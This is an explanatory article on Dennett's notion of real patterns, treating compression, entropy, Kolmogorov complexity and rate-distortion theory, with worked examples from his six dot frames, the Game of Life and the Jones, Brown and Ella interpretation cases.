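# How real patterns depend on an observer's noise tolerance, computing power and interests

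## What a real pattern is

In philosophy, a real pattern is a regularity in data that allows a description shorter than a complete record of the data. Daniel Dennett proposed this test in *Real Patterns* (1991) to explain in what sense beliefs and desires exist. Other philosophers have since applied it to gases, chemical bonds, languages and markets.

From the start, the idea has raised the question of whether a pattern can be real for one observer and not for another. Whether a shorter description exists seems to be a mathematical fact, the same for everyone. Yet people with different senses, amounts of time and purposes pick out different patterns in the same data, and Dennett thought that several of them could be right at once.

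### Six frames of dots

Dennett's example is a set of six pictures, which he calls frames A to F. Each is a rectangle of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety. One program printed all six. It alternated ten black dots with ten white along every row, starting with black, which makes a strip of nine ten-by-ten squares, five black and four white. Dennett calls this design bar code. The program also added noise by flipping the colour of some dots. According to the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology on emergence, the noise in frames A to F was 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent. The bars are almost perfect in D and still visible in A and C, but F looks like static.

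Suppose someone has to send one of these frames down a wire. The crudest way is to send a bit map, which records the color of every dot in order. This takes 900 bits, one per dot, and works equally well for every frame because it doesn't rely on any feature of the image. Compression means using fewer bits to send data that the receiver can still rebuild exactly. Frame D compresses easily because the sender can transmit "bar code" and then list the few dots that don't fit the pattern.

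Dennett took a definition of randomness as incompressibility from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. A series is random if and only if nothing shorter than the verbatim record preserves it. Dennett's criterion for patterns reverses this definition: a pattern exists in some data, and is real, if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". So a pattern can be real even if nobody ever finds it.

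Dennett requires a description to belong to a general system that could have sent any frame. Otherwise, one could name the six frames "A" to "F" and send any of them in three bits. There are 2^900 possible frames of this size, so a system that names each one needs names as long as the bit map. The same counting shows that nearly all possible frames are patternless static. Fewer than 2^890 descriptions are shorter than 890 bits, so no system can shorten more than about one frame in a thousand by more than ten bits.

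### What an exact description costs

The general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string exactly. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, gives the example of 01010101010101010101, which a program can produce by writing "01" ten times. That instruction takes more than twenty bits to spell out, so it saves nothing on a string this short, but it would save a great deal on a million repetitions, because only the number in the instruction grows. A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but the difference between any two languages is never more than a fixed amount. A program in one language will run in another once a translator is put in front of it, and the translator has the same length whatever the string.

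No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so Gładziejewski turns to a workable relative, total description length. For a model M and data D it is

L(M) + L(D | M),

the bits that state the model plus the bits that correct its mistakes. His toy case is the string 0110111001101110. The model "repeat 01 eight times" costs 2 bits and makes ten errors, for a total of 12. The model "repeat 01101111 twice" costs 8 bits and makes two errors, for a total of 10. A verbatim copy costs 16. The second model therefore wins. But the string is in fact 01101110 written twice, so a fourth model, absent from his list, brings the total down to 8 with no errors at all. The method ranks only the models that somebody has thought of, whereas the 1991 criterion covers the ones that nobody has.

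A description of the frames as a bar code plus a list of exceptions has the same two parts. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, says that a typical economical description consists of a short formula for the regular part and a record of every discrepancy. Gładziejewski's toy example counts one bit for each error and none for its location, but in the frames, recording the locations takes nearly all the bits.

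The most literal list gives the address of each flipped dot, and an address for one dot among 900 needs ten bits. Frame D has about nine flipped dots, so its list takes 90 bits, far fewer than the bit map's 900. Frame B has about 90, so its list takes 900 bits, no better than the bit map. Frame A has 225 and needs 2,250 bits. On this scheme only D would contain a real pattern, which is plainly wrong, since anyone can see the bars in A and B too. This is why Dennett's qualification "suitably encoded" matters.

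A better code treats the exceptions as a second picture, in which each of the 900 positions carries the mark "flipped" or "not flipped". When noise is low, almost every mark is "not flipped", and a picture like that compresses well. Entropy measures how well. It is the average number of bits per item that the best possible code needs, given how probable each outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because its results are so rarely news. For two outcomes with probabilities q and 1 − q the formula is

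h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

and h is the binary entropy. If a share q of the dots is flipped, the exceptions cost about 900 × h(q) bits. A small fixed cost for stating the bar code comes on top.

| Frame | Share flipped | h(q) | Bits for the exceptions | Saving on the 900-bit map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 1% | 0.081 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 0.469 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 0.811 | 730 | 170 |
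| E | 33% | 0.915 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 1 | 900 | 0 |

The first percentage point of noise adds by far the most to the description, 73 bits. Between 25 and 33 per cent, each further point adds only about 12. In frame F the description is slightly longer than the bit map, because the sender still has to describe a bar code that the exceptions then wipe out. (The noise came from a pseudo-random generator, so even F has a short description for someone who knows the generator and its starting value.) Ordinary image files also compress less as noise increases. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse with six checkerboard images of 65 KB each. As the noise rose from one image to the next, the compressed files came to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

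Frame E's saving of 77 bits doesn't include the bits needed to state the bar code. In plain English, at eight bits a character, "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white" takes 408 bits, which is more than the saving for E, A or C. If sender and receiver already share a format for striped pictures, a few small numbers will do, perhaps 20 or 30 bits, and E still has a net saving. This difference is the fixed amount by which Kolmogorov complexity varies with the language, and in a picture of 900 dots it can decide whether there is a net saving. It can't in a larger picture, because the saving grows with the number of dots while the bar code takes hardly any more bits to state. At frame E's rate of about 0.085 bits per dot, a window of 10,000 dots would save some 850 bits. Dennett treats each frame as a window on an indefinitely larger body of data, and on that reading his verdict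 about E is safe.

The savings column can also be read in terms of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who knows nothing about frame A is about 1 bit uncertain of any dot's colour, and learning which colour the bar code assigns to that dot reduces the uncertainty to 0.81 bits. The mutual information between bar code and dot is therefore about 0.19 bits, which over 900 dots gives the 170 bits saved. In frame F it is zero, because the bar code doesn't help in guessing a dot.

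### Data not yet seen

A pattern is projectable if it supports better-than-chance predictions about data not yet seen, whereas compression concerns data already in hand. If frame A were extended by ten columns, the next square would be mostly white, and a gambler who bet on white for each dot would win about three bets in four. With frame F, the gambler would win about half the bets and make no money.

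Economy of description and projectability usually go together, but not always. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a very short description but don't help predict the eleventh toss. McAllister therefore reads Dennett as offering two separate criteria, although Dennett's definition of a real pattern mentions only economy of description. Later authors have relied more on projectability. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman counts something as a real pattern if it is indispensable to projectable generalisations that predict and explain how the world behaves, and he offers this as a general criterion of what exists.

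### The Game of Life and the three stances

The dots in the frames stay where they are. For patterns that move and interact, Dennett turned to the Game of Life, a toy universe devised by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of square cells, each of them ON or OFF, and time advances in ticks. At every tick each cell follows one rule, which depends on how many of its eight neighbours are ON:

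- with exactly two, the cell stays as it is;
- with exactly three, it is ON at the next tick;
- with any other number, it is OFF.

In Conway's Game of Life, a single rule for cells determines everything that happens. Three ON cells in a row become three in a column, then a row again, for ever. A five-cell group called the glider changes shape over four ticks, then returns to its original shape one cell further along a diagonal. Another configuration, the eater, can destroy a glider that runs into it and repair itself within four ticks. Nothing moves at the level of cells, since each cell is a fixed place on the grid, but at the level of gliders there are lasting objects that travel and get eaten. The rule for cells has no exceptions, whereas generalisations about gliders need a "usually" or a "provided nothing encroaches", because stray debris can break a glider.

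Describing Life in terms of gliders mainly saves calculation. Gładziejewski measures the saving in bits, and tracking objects does take fewer bits than recording the state of every cell at every step. But that comparison overstates the advantage, because Life is deterministic, so the opening position and the rule are enough to regenerate the whole history without error. After 4,000 ticks on an empty plane, a glider has moved 1,000 cells down and 1,000 across, which anyone can work out in their head. Getting the same result without tracking the glider means applying the rule 4,000 times to every cell in the region. Ladyman calls these patterns computational for much the same reason, since the fine-grained description remains available in principle but requires far more calculation.

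The savings grow with the size of the configuration. Gliders, eaters and other parts can form a universal Turing machine, a device able to run any program, so a region of the Life grid could play chess against itself. The science writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine with such a computer inside would need about 10^13 cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across and would look like a hazy glow to someone who did not know what it was.

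An observer who does know can choose among three stances, Dennett's word for strategies of prediction. From the physical stance, the observer predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws that govern it, which here means applying the rule cell by cell. From the design stance, the observer predicts that the parts will do what they are for, so the eaters will eat and the tape reader will read its tape. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, works out White's best move, and expects the configuration to make it. This takes a moment's thought about chess, whereas the physical stance requires tracing a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or roughly 10^18 applications of the rule.

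Predicting this way risks error, because the chess program may play badly, or debris may drift in and wreck the machine in mid-game. Where the stances conflict, a physical prediction is more reliable than a design prediction, and a design prediction is more reliable than an intentional one, but the more reliable prediction usually takes too much computation to be practical. Dennett thinks the same is true of people. Anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick flies at him, but nobody will ever do it by tracing the photons to his eye and the neurotransmitters to his muscles.

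Ladyman warns against taking the Game of Life too literally as a model of the world. In Life, the cells are a bottom level that determines everything else, but whether the actual world has such a level is an open question. Gliders also show up in only one kind of data, whereas temperature shows up in many, and scientists came to accept atoms because unrelated measurements agreed about them. Life has no equivalent of this cross-checking, so it is a better guide to how one description can stand in for another than to how scientists decide that something exists.

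### Neither things in the head nor useful fictions

Dennett developed this account to support an argument about folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by what they believe and want. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are formulae in the head, written in a language of thought, and that folk psychology works because it picks up an orderly process in the brain despite some noise. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace beliefs altogether. In Dennett's account, Richard Rorty thought the pattern was only in the eye of the beholder.

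Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are handy simplifications and strictly false, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett replied that abstract objects are easy to define. The centre of the smallest sphere around every sock he ever lost, for example, exists as much as any other mathematical point does. A centre of gravity deserves more respect because it helps describe real forces. The notion of a pattern was meant to make this vague idea of usefulness measurable.

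Dennett argues, against Fodor, that order in data does not require a matching orderly mechanism behind it. He made a second set of frames in nearly the opposite way to the first. He scattered black dots so that they clustered around five evenly spaced columns, then repeatedly placed a small window at random on the picture and gave every dot inside it the majority colour. This produced sharp-edged bars, though no step of the process contained one. An observer can tell the two sets apart by looking closely, because the edges in the second vary by a dot or so, but it can still be rational to ignore the difference and call both bar code. Human behaviour might be like the second set, with selection and the discreteness of words producing the sharp edges.

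Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, distinguishes two kinds of noise. Noise may disrupt a signal that was once clean, or it may be present from the start, like the hiss in a sound recording, with no clean version behind it. The six frames have the first kind because they were made by adding noise to a clean pattern. The argument about beliefs needs the second kind, which weakens the analogy, though the second set of frames partly fixes this.

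Dennett argues that beliefs are not fictions because attributing them helps people win bets about behaviour. People who use folk psychology predict one another successfully all the time. Astrology also gives its followers a rich system of patterns, but nobody has made a fortune by betting on them. Dennett adds that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the meaning passers-by can read in it predicts the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does. Millhouse, who co-edited the 2026 collection in which McAllister's chapter appears, makes a parallel case for science in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). He thinks information theory can show in what sense an imperfect model still gives us information about reality, whereas many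 people conclude from the idealisations in scientific models that all such models are useful fictions to some extent.

Dennett called his position mild realism, though Brons notes that others more often label it instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only tools for prediction. His closest ally, Donald Davidson, also tied the reality of beliefs to patterns in behaviour, but he compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, two ways of stating the same facts. Dennett thought that two interpreters could instead find different patterns in one person and make different predictions, yet both do well over the long run, with no further fact to settle which of them was right.

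## What exactly depends on the observer

Two people who disagree about whether a pattern is real may be answering different questions. Four are easy to run together:

- which patterns exist in the data, by Dennett's compression test;
- which of them a given observer can detect;
- which are worth using, given what the observer wants and can afford;
- which belong in an ontology, an account of the kinds of thing that exist.

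A short description of a text can exist even if an observer can't find it or has no use for it. An encrypted letter has such a description because the key and the original English are enough to regenerate the coded text, and English compresses well. An eavesdropper without the key can't find that description, and a courier who charges by weight has no use for it. None of this settles whether the letter's meaning exists in addition to the marks on the paper.

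### Two readings of Dennett

On a weak reading of *Real Patterns*, the observer affects only whether a pattern is detected and used. Dennett supports this reading when he says a pattern can be real even if nobody ever finds it. He also says that creatures with other senses or interests might readily perceive patterns that people miss, and that those patterns would have been there all along. Training also affects which patterns an observer detects. Expert chess players can accurately recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse with the same pieces placed at random.

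Other passages support a stronger reading, on which reality itself depends partly on observers. Dennett says that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and that this gives the notion a loose but unbreakable link to observers. Near the end he imagines two equally real patterns in one person's behaviour and concludes that the choice between them would be "up to the observer".

Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, finds the same tension in Dennett's earlier work, which treats belief as perfectly objective and yet discernible only to someone who adopts a certain predictive strategy. He also reports the philosopher John Haugeland's objection that the V people see in a flock of birds may be a feature only of their way of seeing it, not of the flock. Engel answers on Dennett's behalf that a pattern need only be recognisable in principle. The test is mathematical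 (the data must not be random), so it requires no actual observer.

This answer establishes that patterns exist, but the "up to the observer" passage is about choosing among patterns that all pass the test. According to Gładziejewski, how accurately a program describes the data does not depend on the observer. But data usually allow many good compressions, and an agent has to choose among them by weighing lost detail, predictive accuracy and how hard each is to use. Most of Dennett's paper fits this weak reading.

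### Three attitudes to noise

A single observer may describe a single frame in different ways on different days. Dennett distinguishes three attitudes, which for frame A give these descriptions:

- bar code with the following exceptions: 7, 8, 11 and so on, for someone who wants every detail;
- bar code with 25 per cent noise, for someone who cares how much noise there is but not where it falls;
- bar code, for someone who ignores the noise.

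The middle description replaces some 730 bits of exceptions with a single number. Under it, A and C count as the same pattern, although their flipped dots differ. A copy-editor goes further and removes the noise. Dennett's example is a sentence full of wrong vowels. He wanted the printer to leave it misspelt, but didn't mind which misspellings appeared.

Suppose a receiver gets the message "bar code with 25 per cent noise" and prints a bar code with a quarter of its dots flipped at random. The result will look like frame A but differ from it at about 338 of the 900 dots, because the new flips mostly miss the old ones. A clean bar code would look less like A but differ from it at only 225 dots. Which copy is better depends on what the receiver wants it for, though the two counts are the same for everyone. Rate-distortion theory quantifies this kind of trade-off.

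The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a short note on Dennett's paper, distinguishes describing one particular signal, as Dennett asks, from reproducing an ensemble, the whole family of signals that a random process might have produced. Randomness is highly compressible when the aim is to reproduce an ensemble, since anyone can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. Frame F has no exact description shorter than the bit map, but "toss a coin for each dot" describes its ensemble completely. Even which patterns exist therefore depends on what a description must preserve. Dennett's definition requires exact recovery, and his more relaxed attitudes change that requirement.

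### Jones and Brown

Dennett next imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones relies on plain bar code as it appears in frame E, so he is wrong 33 per cent of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. His pattern is much more complicated, but he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

On a one-unit bet at even odds, someone with error rate e gains on average

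(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

Jones gains 0.34 per bet and Brown 0.90, so both get rich. Brown says his pattern is more real and Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that it is a matter of taste, and that his simple system lets him place more bets. Jones earns more than Brown if he places more than about 2.65 times as many bets (0.90/0.34).

Brown might be right in the sense that his complete description of the data could be shorter than Jones's. By the entropy formula, listing the exceptions to Jones's pattern takes 823 bits for 900 dots, and listing the exceptions to Brown's takes 258. Brown's complete description is therefore shorter if his extra rule takes fewer than 565 bits to state. Whether it is shorter is a fact about the data, which Jones's winnings don't change. But Dennett's criterion requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, so Jones's pattern can be real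 even if Brown's compresses the data better.

Which pattern pays better depends on the terms of the bet, so "a matter of taste" isn't quite right either. Suppose a correct bet wins one unit and a mistake costs three. Jones then loses an average of 0.32 units per bet, and loses his money sooner if he bets faster, while Brown still gains 0.80. If the two bet against each other at even odds whenever their predictions differ, Brown will finish about 28 units ahead for every hundred dots, which is the difference between their error rates, so Jones can get rich only by finding customers who know less than Brown.

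Dennett thinks that evolution and culture determine most of these choices for us. In an example he takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects while an anteater averages over an area full of ants, and neither is mistaken. Scientists make similar choices when they use Newton's mechanics for everyday engineering, even though Einstein's is more accurate.

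Dennett concludes from such cases that the ontology of everyday life has a "deeply pragmatic source". That may explain how people came to count insects, or beliefs, among the things that exist, but it doesn't show that usefulness makes them exist. An engineer, for example, can use Newton's mechanics without believing that time is absolute.

### Ella

The contest over dots has a winner once someone states the odds, but Dennett also gives a harder case, in which Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. Each attributes a system of beliefs and desires to her and uses it to predict her actions. The two systems are broadly similar but idealise her differently, and on one occasion Brown predicts that she will take her own life while Jones predicts that she won't.

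If Brown turns out to be right, Dennett denies that this must show that Brown's interpretation was better. Brown put his mistakes about smaller things, such as whether Ella would order steak or lobster, down to noise, and Jones can do the same with this one. Over the years each will be right in some of their disagreements, and there may be no pattern that would help either of them improve. A close study of Ella's last moments would have favoured Brown, but it would have meant leaving the intentional stance for details both men had agreed to ignore. Dennett still allows that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, for instance when it can be defended only with a string of far-fetched excuses.

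He disagrees with Davidson here. Both accept W. V. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, according to which two translation manuals can fit everything a speaker does and still differ, with no fact to decide between them. Davidson thought this almost trivial. As Engel presents his view, we use our own sentences to measure other minds much as we use numbers to measure temperature. Many assignments work, and the facts are whatever stays the same across them.

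Davidson's temperature analogy requires a rule for converting one description into the other. The rule F = 1.8C + 32 converts each Celsius reading into exactly one Fahrenheit reading, so users of the two scales never bet differently on whether a pond will freeze. No such rule converts Brown's interpretation of Ella into Jones's, because Brown and Jones do bet differently. If cases like Ella's are possible, the analogy doesn't cover them. Dennett also mentions an intermediate case, in which two people agree exactly about what a device will do but take it for different Turing machines. Both think the device sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett thinks there is no answer to which machine it really is.

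Whether Ella's case supports the strong reading depends on how much the tie between the two men proves. Suppose they make a hundred predictions each. They agree on 90 and are right about 85 of those, and each is right about five of the other ten, so both score 90 per cent. A third person who has studied both systems could bet only where they agree and be right about 94 per cent of the time. Where they disagree, she would call the outcome a toss-up. The record gives her no reason to prefer Brown to Jones, and she should trust neither of them where they differ, including on the most important prediction.

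A mathematical result lends some support to the same conclusion. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in 2001 that the smallest model that predicts a signal as well as possible is unique, apart from exceptions of probability zero. The Bactra Review cites the theorem in connection with Dennett and Quine but leaves open how it affects their views. Applied to Ella, the theorem would suggest that there is a single best set of odds on what she will do, and that Brown and Jones have simplified it in different ways. This application is shaky because the theorem concerns ensembles, and Ella is a single case. The best model might also be far too large for anyone to use, and its parts might look nothing like beliefs. So the theorem leaves room for a choice among simplifications but makes it doubtful that the most predictive model is also a matter of choice.

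Other philosophers have tried to use the same ideas to support a stronger realism. In *Really Real Patterns* (2022), Tyler Millhouse proposes judging the degree to which a physical system has a pattern by how short a program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. By that test, Brown and Jones would tie only if their winnings were equal and the programs leading from Ella's physical states to the beliefs each attributes to her were also about equally short. Brons instead uses the noise analogy to argue that a belief report only describes what someone believes and never specifies its exact content. Two differing reports could then both describe Ella fairly well, as two sketches can resemble one face. Engel, however, judges Dennett's notion of a pattern too indeterminate to support realism about the mind, and thinks Davidson's is better but doesn't remove the difficulty.

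### Formats and languages

Observers also receive the data in different forms. Dennett imagines rewriting frame B in hexadecimal, a notation that replaces every four bits with one of sixteen symbols, 0 to 9 and A to F. He thinks a reader would be hard pressed to tell the result from a random series. The rewriting spreads the noise, because a symbol stays the same only if all four of its dots do. Flipping 10 per cent of the dots therefore changes about 34 per cent of the symbols.

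However, the example is weaker than Dennett makes it sound. With black as 1 and white as 0, the first row begins FFC00FFC00 before noise is added. With noise, about 54 per cent of the 225 symbols will still be either F or 0, compared with 12.5 per cent in a random series, so a reader who sees no bars can still detect a pattern by counting symbols. Changing the format makes the pattern harder to detect but hardly affects whether it exists, because a few lines of code can turn the symbols back into dots.

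A change of language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, a result called the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V, and every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U(x) is the complexity of x on machine U, and c is the length of the longer of the two translators between the machines' languages.

The theorem sets no limit on how large c can be. A language could use the single bit 1 to mean frame F and a 0 to introduce an ordinary program. It could send any frame, so it would meet Dennett's demand for a general system, and every other message would be only one bit longer. But frame F, the one that looks like static, would shrink from 900 bits to one. The language's definition would have to contain a copy of F, so a translator into an ordinary language would need about 900 bits, as many as the data. With c that large, the theorem gives no useful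 information about a single frame.

One remedy is to count the length of the language's definition as part of the description. Another is to fix the language before anyone sees the data. Neither singles out one correct language, but fixing it in advance makes large savings by chance very rare. By the counting argument that shows most frames are patternless, no language can shorten more than about one frame in five hundred billion by forty bits or more. Frame D's description saves over 800 bits, so the choice of language can't make its bar code a coincidence, though it can decide borderline cases in short data.

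### Relative, but not a matter of opinion

The claim "Frame A contains a pattern" is incomplete until someone specifies the language, what the description must preserve and how much calculation is allowed. The claim is then true or false for everyone, so Jones can check that Brown's pattern exists even if he would never use it. Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger sitting in a train may be at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Once someone specifies what her speed is measured against, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

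The comparison with speed is limited, because descriptions of patterns often convert in one direction only. The passenger's two speeds convert into each other by adding or subtracting 100, and observers in different states of motion expect the same events. McAllister recalls Einstein's example of a magnet and a conductor. Physicists had explained the resulting current differently depending on which one was moving, but the measurements were the same, and Einstein concluded that only relative motion mattered. With patterns, someone who has the full list of exceptions to bar code can work out the noise rate, but someone with only the rate can't recover the list. Jones likewise can't derive Brown's bets from his own. So some descriptions of patterns carry more information than others, which isn't true of speeds measured from different reference points. The fact that a claim about patterns is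 relative to a setting therefore doesn't show that all settings are equally good.

The settings are also mostly matters of fact rather than opinion. How much Jones will lose from a mistake and how fast he can calculate are facts about him, and he can be wrong about them.

The implications for ontology are more disputed. Chakravartty (2011), in *Scientific Realism and Ontological Relativity*, starts from biology, where biologists sort organisms into species in at least four ways: by resemblance, interbreeding, ecological role and line of descent. These give different groupings, and biologists use each for different purposes. He argues that a realist can accept this as long as the convention can be separated from what is there. Properties cluster in nature. An electron's mass, charge and spin always occur together, while the traits of a breeding population cluster more loosely. These clusters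 exist regardless of which ones biologists choose to call species.

The separation is easy for the frames of dots, because one can write the settings down next to the claim, but it is harder for Ella. In Dennett's picture of the two interpretations, the dots stand for beliefs and desires, not for movements or brain cells, so the interpreters have already made some choices before anyone looks for a pattern. A neutral bit map would have to record her behaviour or physical states.

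Ladyman also combines realism with relativity to scale. He cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a material particle if the distances between its parts can be neglected for the purposes of the investigation. A planet can therefore be a particle for some purposes, but classical mechanics doesn't work for electrons, whatever the purpose. Similarly, the number of tectonic plates depends on exactly how geologists define them, but everybody agrees on the major ones.

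The two accounts differ in how much they count as real. Chakravartty accepts that innumerable groupings exist in nature, whether or not any science has a use for them. Ladyman requires a pattern to be indispensable to prediction and explanation, which gives a much shorter list, provided that some test can identify which patterns qualify. McAllister argues that no test can, and that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

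## Noise tolerance measured by rate-distortion theory

Noise tolerance is the amount of mismatch between description and data that an observer accepts. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives how much shorter a description can become as the observer accepts more mismatch. Engineers use it for lossy compression, which shrinks photo and sound files by permanently discarding some detail.

The theory starts from a distortion measure, a function d(x, y) that scores how bad it is to receive y when the data were x. For pictures made of dots, the simplest measure is Hamming distortion, which scores each wrong dot 1 and each right dot 0, so the average distortion is the share of dots that are wrong.

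The rate-distortion function R(D) is the fewest bits per symbol that keep the average distortion at or below D. Shannon proved that it equals the smallest mutual information between the data X and a copy Y that is accurate enough:

R(D) = min I(X; Y), subject to average d(X, Y) ≤ D.

### The calculation for frame A

Suppose the receiver already knows that frame A is a bar code and needs only the marks that tell flipped dots from the rest. If the flips are independent and affect a share p of the dots, where p is at most one half, then

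R(D) = h(p) − h(D) for D up to p,

and R(D) is zero for any larger D. Here h is the binary entropy from the table of frames.

The first half of the derivation shows that no description can be shorter than h(p) − h(D) bits per mark. Before the message arrives, the receiver has h(p) bits of uncertainty about each mark. Afterwards, the receiver has a copy in which at most a fraction D of the marks are wrong, but doesn't know which ones. This remaining uncertainty is at most h(D) bits per mark, so the message must have supplied at least the difference.

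The second half shows that a description of this length is enough. Among n dots there are about 2^(n h(p)) likely lists of exceptions. One approximate list can stand in for the roughly 2^(n h(D)) lists that differ from it in at most Dn places. If the sets covered by the approximate lists hardly overlap, the sender needs only 2^(n(h(p) − h(D))) approximate lists, and naming one takes n(h(p) − h(D)) bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that such an efficient covering exists, apart from a correction that grows only with the logarithm of n.

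Frame A has p = 0.25 and 900 dots, which gives these minimum lengths:

| Tolerance | Wrong dots allowed | Bits beyond the bar code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 730 |
| 1% | 9 | 657 |
| 5% | 45 | 472 |
| 10% | 90 | 308 |
| 15% | 135 | 181 |
| 20% | 180 | 80 |
| 25% | 225 | 0 |

An observer saves the most bits per dot by accepting the first few wrong dots. The first nine save about eight bits each, while the last 45 save fewer than two each.

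Leaving 90 of the 225 exceptions off the list meets the 10 per cent tolerance, but listing the other 135 still takes about 549 bits. Listing every exception in 60 per cent of the frame and none in the rest takes 438. The ideal code gets down to 308 by using lists with small errors throughout the frame. A typical list marks about 169 dots as flipped, of which 17 were not, and misses about 73 that were.

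Nobody could use that code, because sender and receiver would have to share about 2^308 approximate lists, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shannon's theorem gives the minimum length of a description but not a method for finding one that short. It also applies to very long sequences, so for a picture of only 900 dots the corrections could add tens of bits. The tolerance is an average, so a code may exceed it on some frames if it stays below it on others.

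The calculation also assumes a known source, here independent flips at a rate of 25 per cent. If the noise has some order, like the order Brown found in frame E, the true minimum is lower. Nobody knows the source for photographs, and de Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, question whether the things people compress all come from one probability distribution.

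### Which errors count

The table for frame A treats all wrong dots alike, but Dennett's three attitudes to noise don't, and they amount to three distortion measures. The table below gives the distortion under each measure for the same two possible copies of frame A, a clean bar code and a bar code with fresh random flips. The last column gives the bits needed for a copy with zero distortion.

| What the observer minds | Clean bar code | Bar code with fresh noise | Bits beyond the bar code for zero cost |
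| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every wrong dot | 225 | about 338 | 730 |
| A wrong number of flipped dots | 225 | 0 | under 10 |
| Wrong bars only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two measures rank the copies in opposite orders, so no single scale of tolerance from strict to lax can represent both. An observer can be strict about the amount of noise, which a dot-by-dot count doesn't record.

The number of changed dots can also be a poor measure of how much the bars have changed. If a clean bar code slides two columns sideways, 180 of its dots change, as many as with 20 per cent scattered noise. If it slides ten columns, every dot changes, although the picture is still a strip of black and white squares. An observer who cares about the width of the bars would accept both shifts, but an observer who cares about their position would reject them.

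Text has the same problem, because one extra letter near the start shifts every later letter. De Rooij and Vitányi therefore used edit distortion, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. They applied it to a passage from an Oscar Wilde novel with 68 random changes of these kinds. They also gave their program the rest of the novel's first two chapters, because they thought it impractical to remove spelling errors without some other knowledge of the language.

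Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, varied the kind of error that a judge would accept and measured the effect on description length. They used 64 stories of 55 to 160 words from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. The sender wrote a short summary or a structured list of events, and a small language model had eight attempts to regenerate the story from it, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the model's random choices). A second language model, acting as the judge, compared each attempt with the original. If it accepted one, the sender transmitted the summary or event list and the number of the seed. Otherwise, the sender transmitted the exact story.

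The judge's standard had five levels. The lowest required only that the story's characters be preserved. The next three added the conflict, the main events and the ending in turn, and the highest also required an overall verdict of "correct". For both summaries and event lists, the average description got longer as the standard rose, approaching the 445.5 bits needed for an exact copy.

This result was nearly guaranteed because Qin and Zhang rescored the same saved attempts at every level. Any attempt that passes a strict standard also passes the looser ones, so tightening the standard could only remove options. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the increase can be measured for something as loose as "the same plot" than that it occurs. Qin and Zhang also acknowledge that the sample is small and the judging model makes errors.

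For these stories, what the sender and receiver know in advance matters more than how much error they accept. The ordinary compressor gzip needed 2,820 bits per story for an exact copy. Sharing a language model saved about 2,375 of those bits without introducing any errors. Accepting any output, however wrong, could have saved only the remaining 445. These savings don't account for the size of the model, which the sender and receiver already have.

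### Tolerances that the data favour

In all these cases someone chooses the tolerance from outside, but sometimes the data make one choice stand out. Suppose the receiver of frame A no longer has the bar code. A solid black rectangle takes almost no bits to describe and is wrong at about 425 dots. Adding the bar code takes perhaps 25 bits in a shared format for striped pictures and cuts the errors to 225, or eight fewer for each bit. The next 80 bits remove only 45 errors, about one for every two bits. A graph of errors against description length therefore drops steeply and then levels off at a tolerance of 25 per cent.

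Vereshchagin and Vitányi study such graphs for single strings, without any assumption about a source. They replace Shannon's average with Kolmogorov complexity K:

r_x(D) = min K(y), over all y with d(x, y) ≤ D.

This is the length of the shortest program for any copy within distance D of the string x. Their work generalises a proposal by Andrei Kolmogorov called the structure function, which describes a set of strings that contains x instead of a copy of x:

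φ_x(k) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

Here k is the number of bits allowed for describing the set, and log₂|S| is the number of further bits needed to pick out x from its members. With almost no bits for the set, the best choice is the set of all 900-dot frames, and picking out frame A takes 900 bits. About 35 bits are enough to specify the set of frames that differ from bar code at exactly 225 dots, and picking out frame A then takes about 725 bits, 175 fewer. If the flips are truly random, each further bit used to narrow the set reduces the number needed to pick out frame A by only one, so the total stays at about 760.

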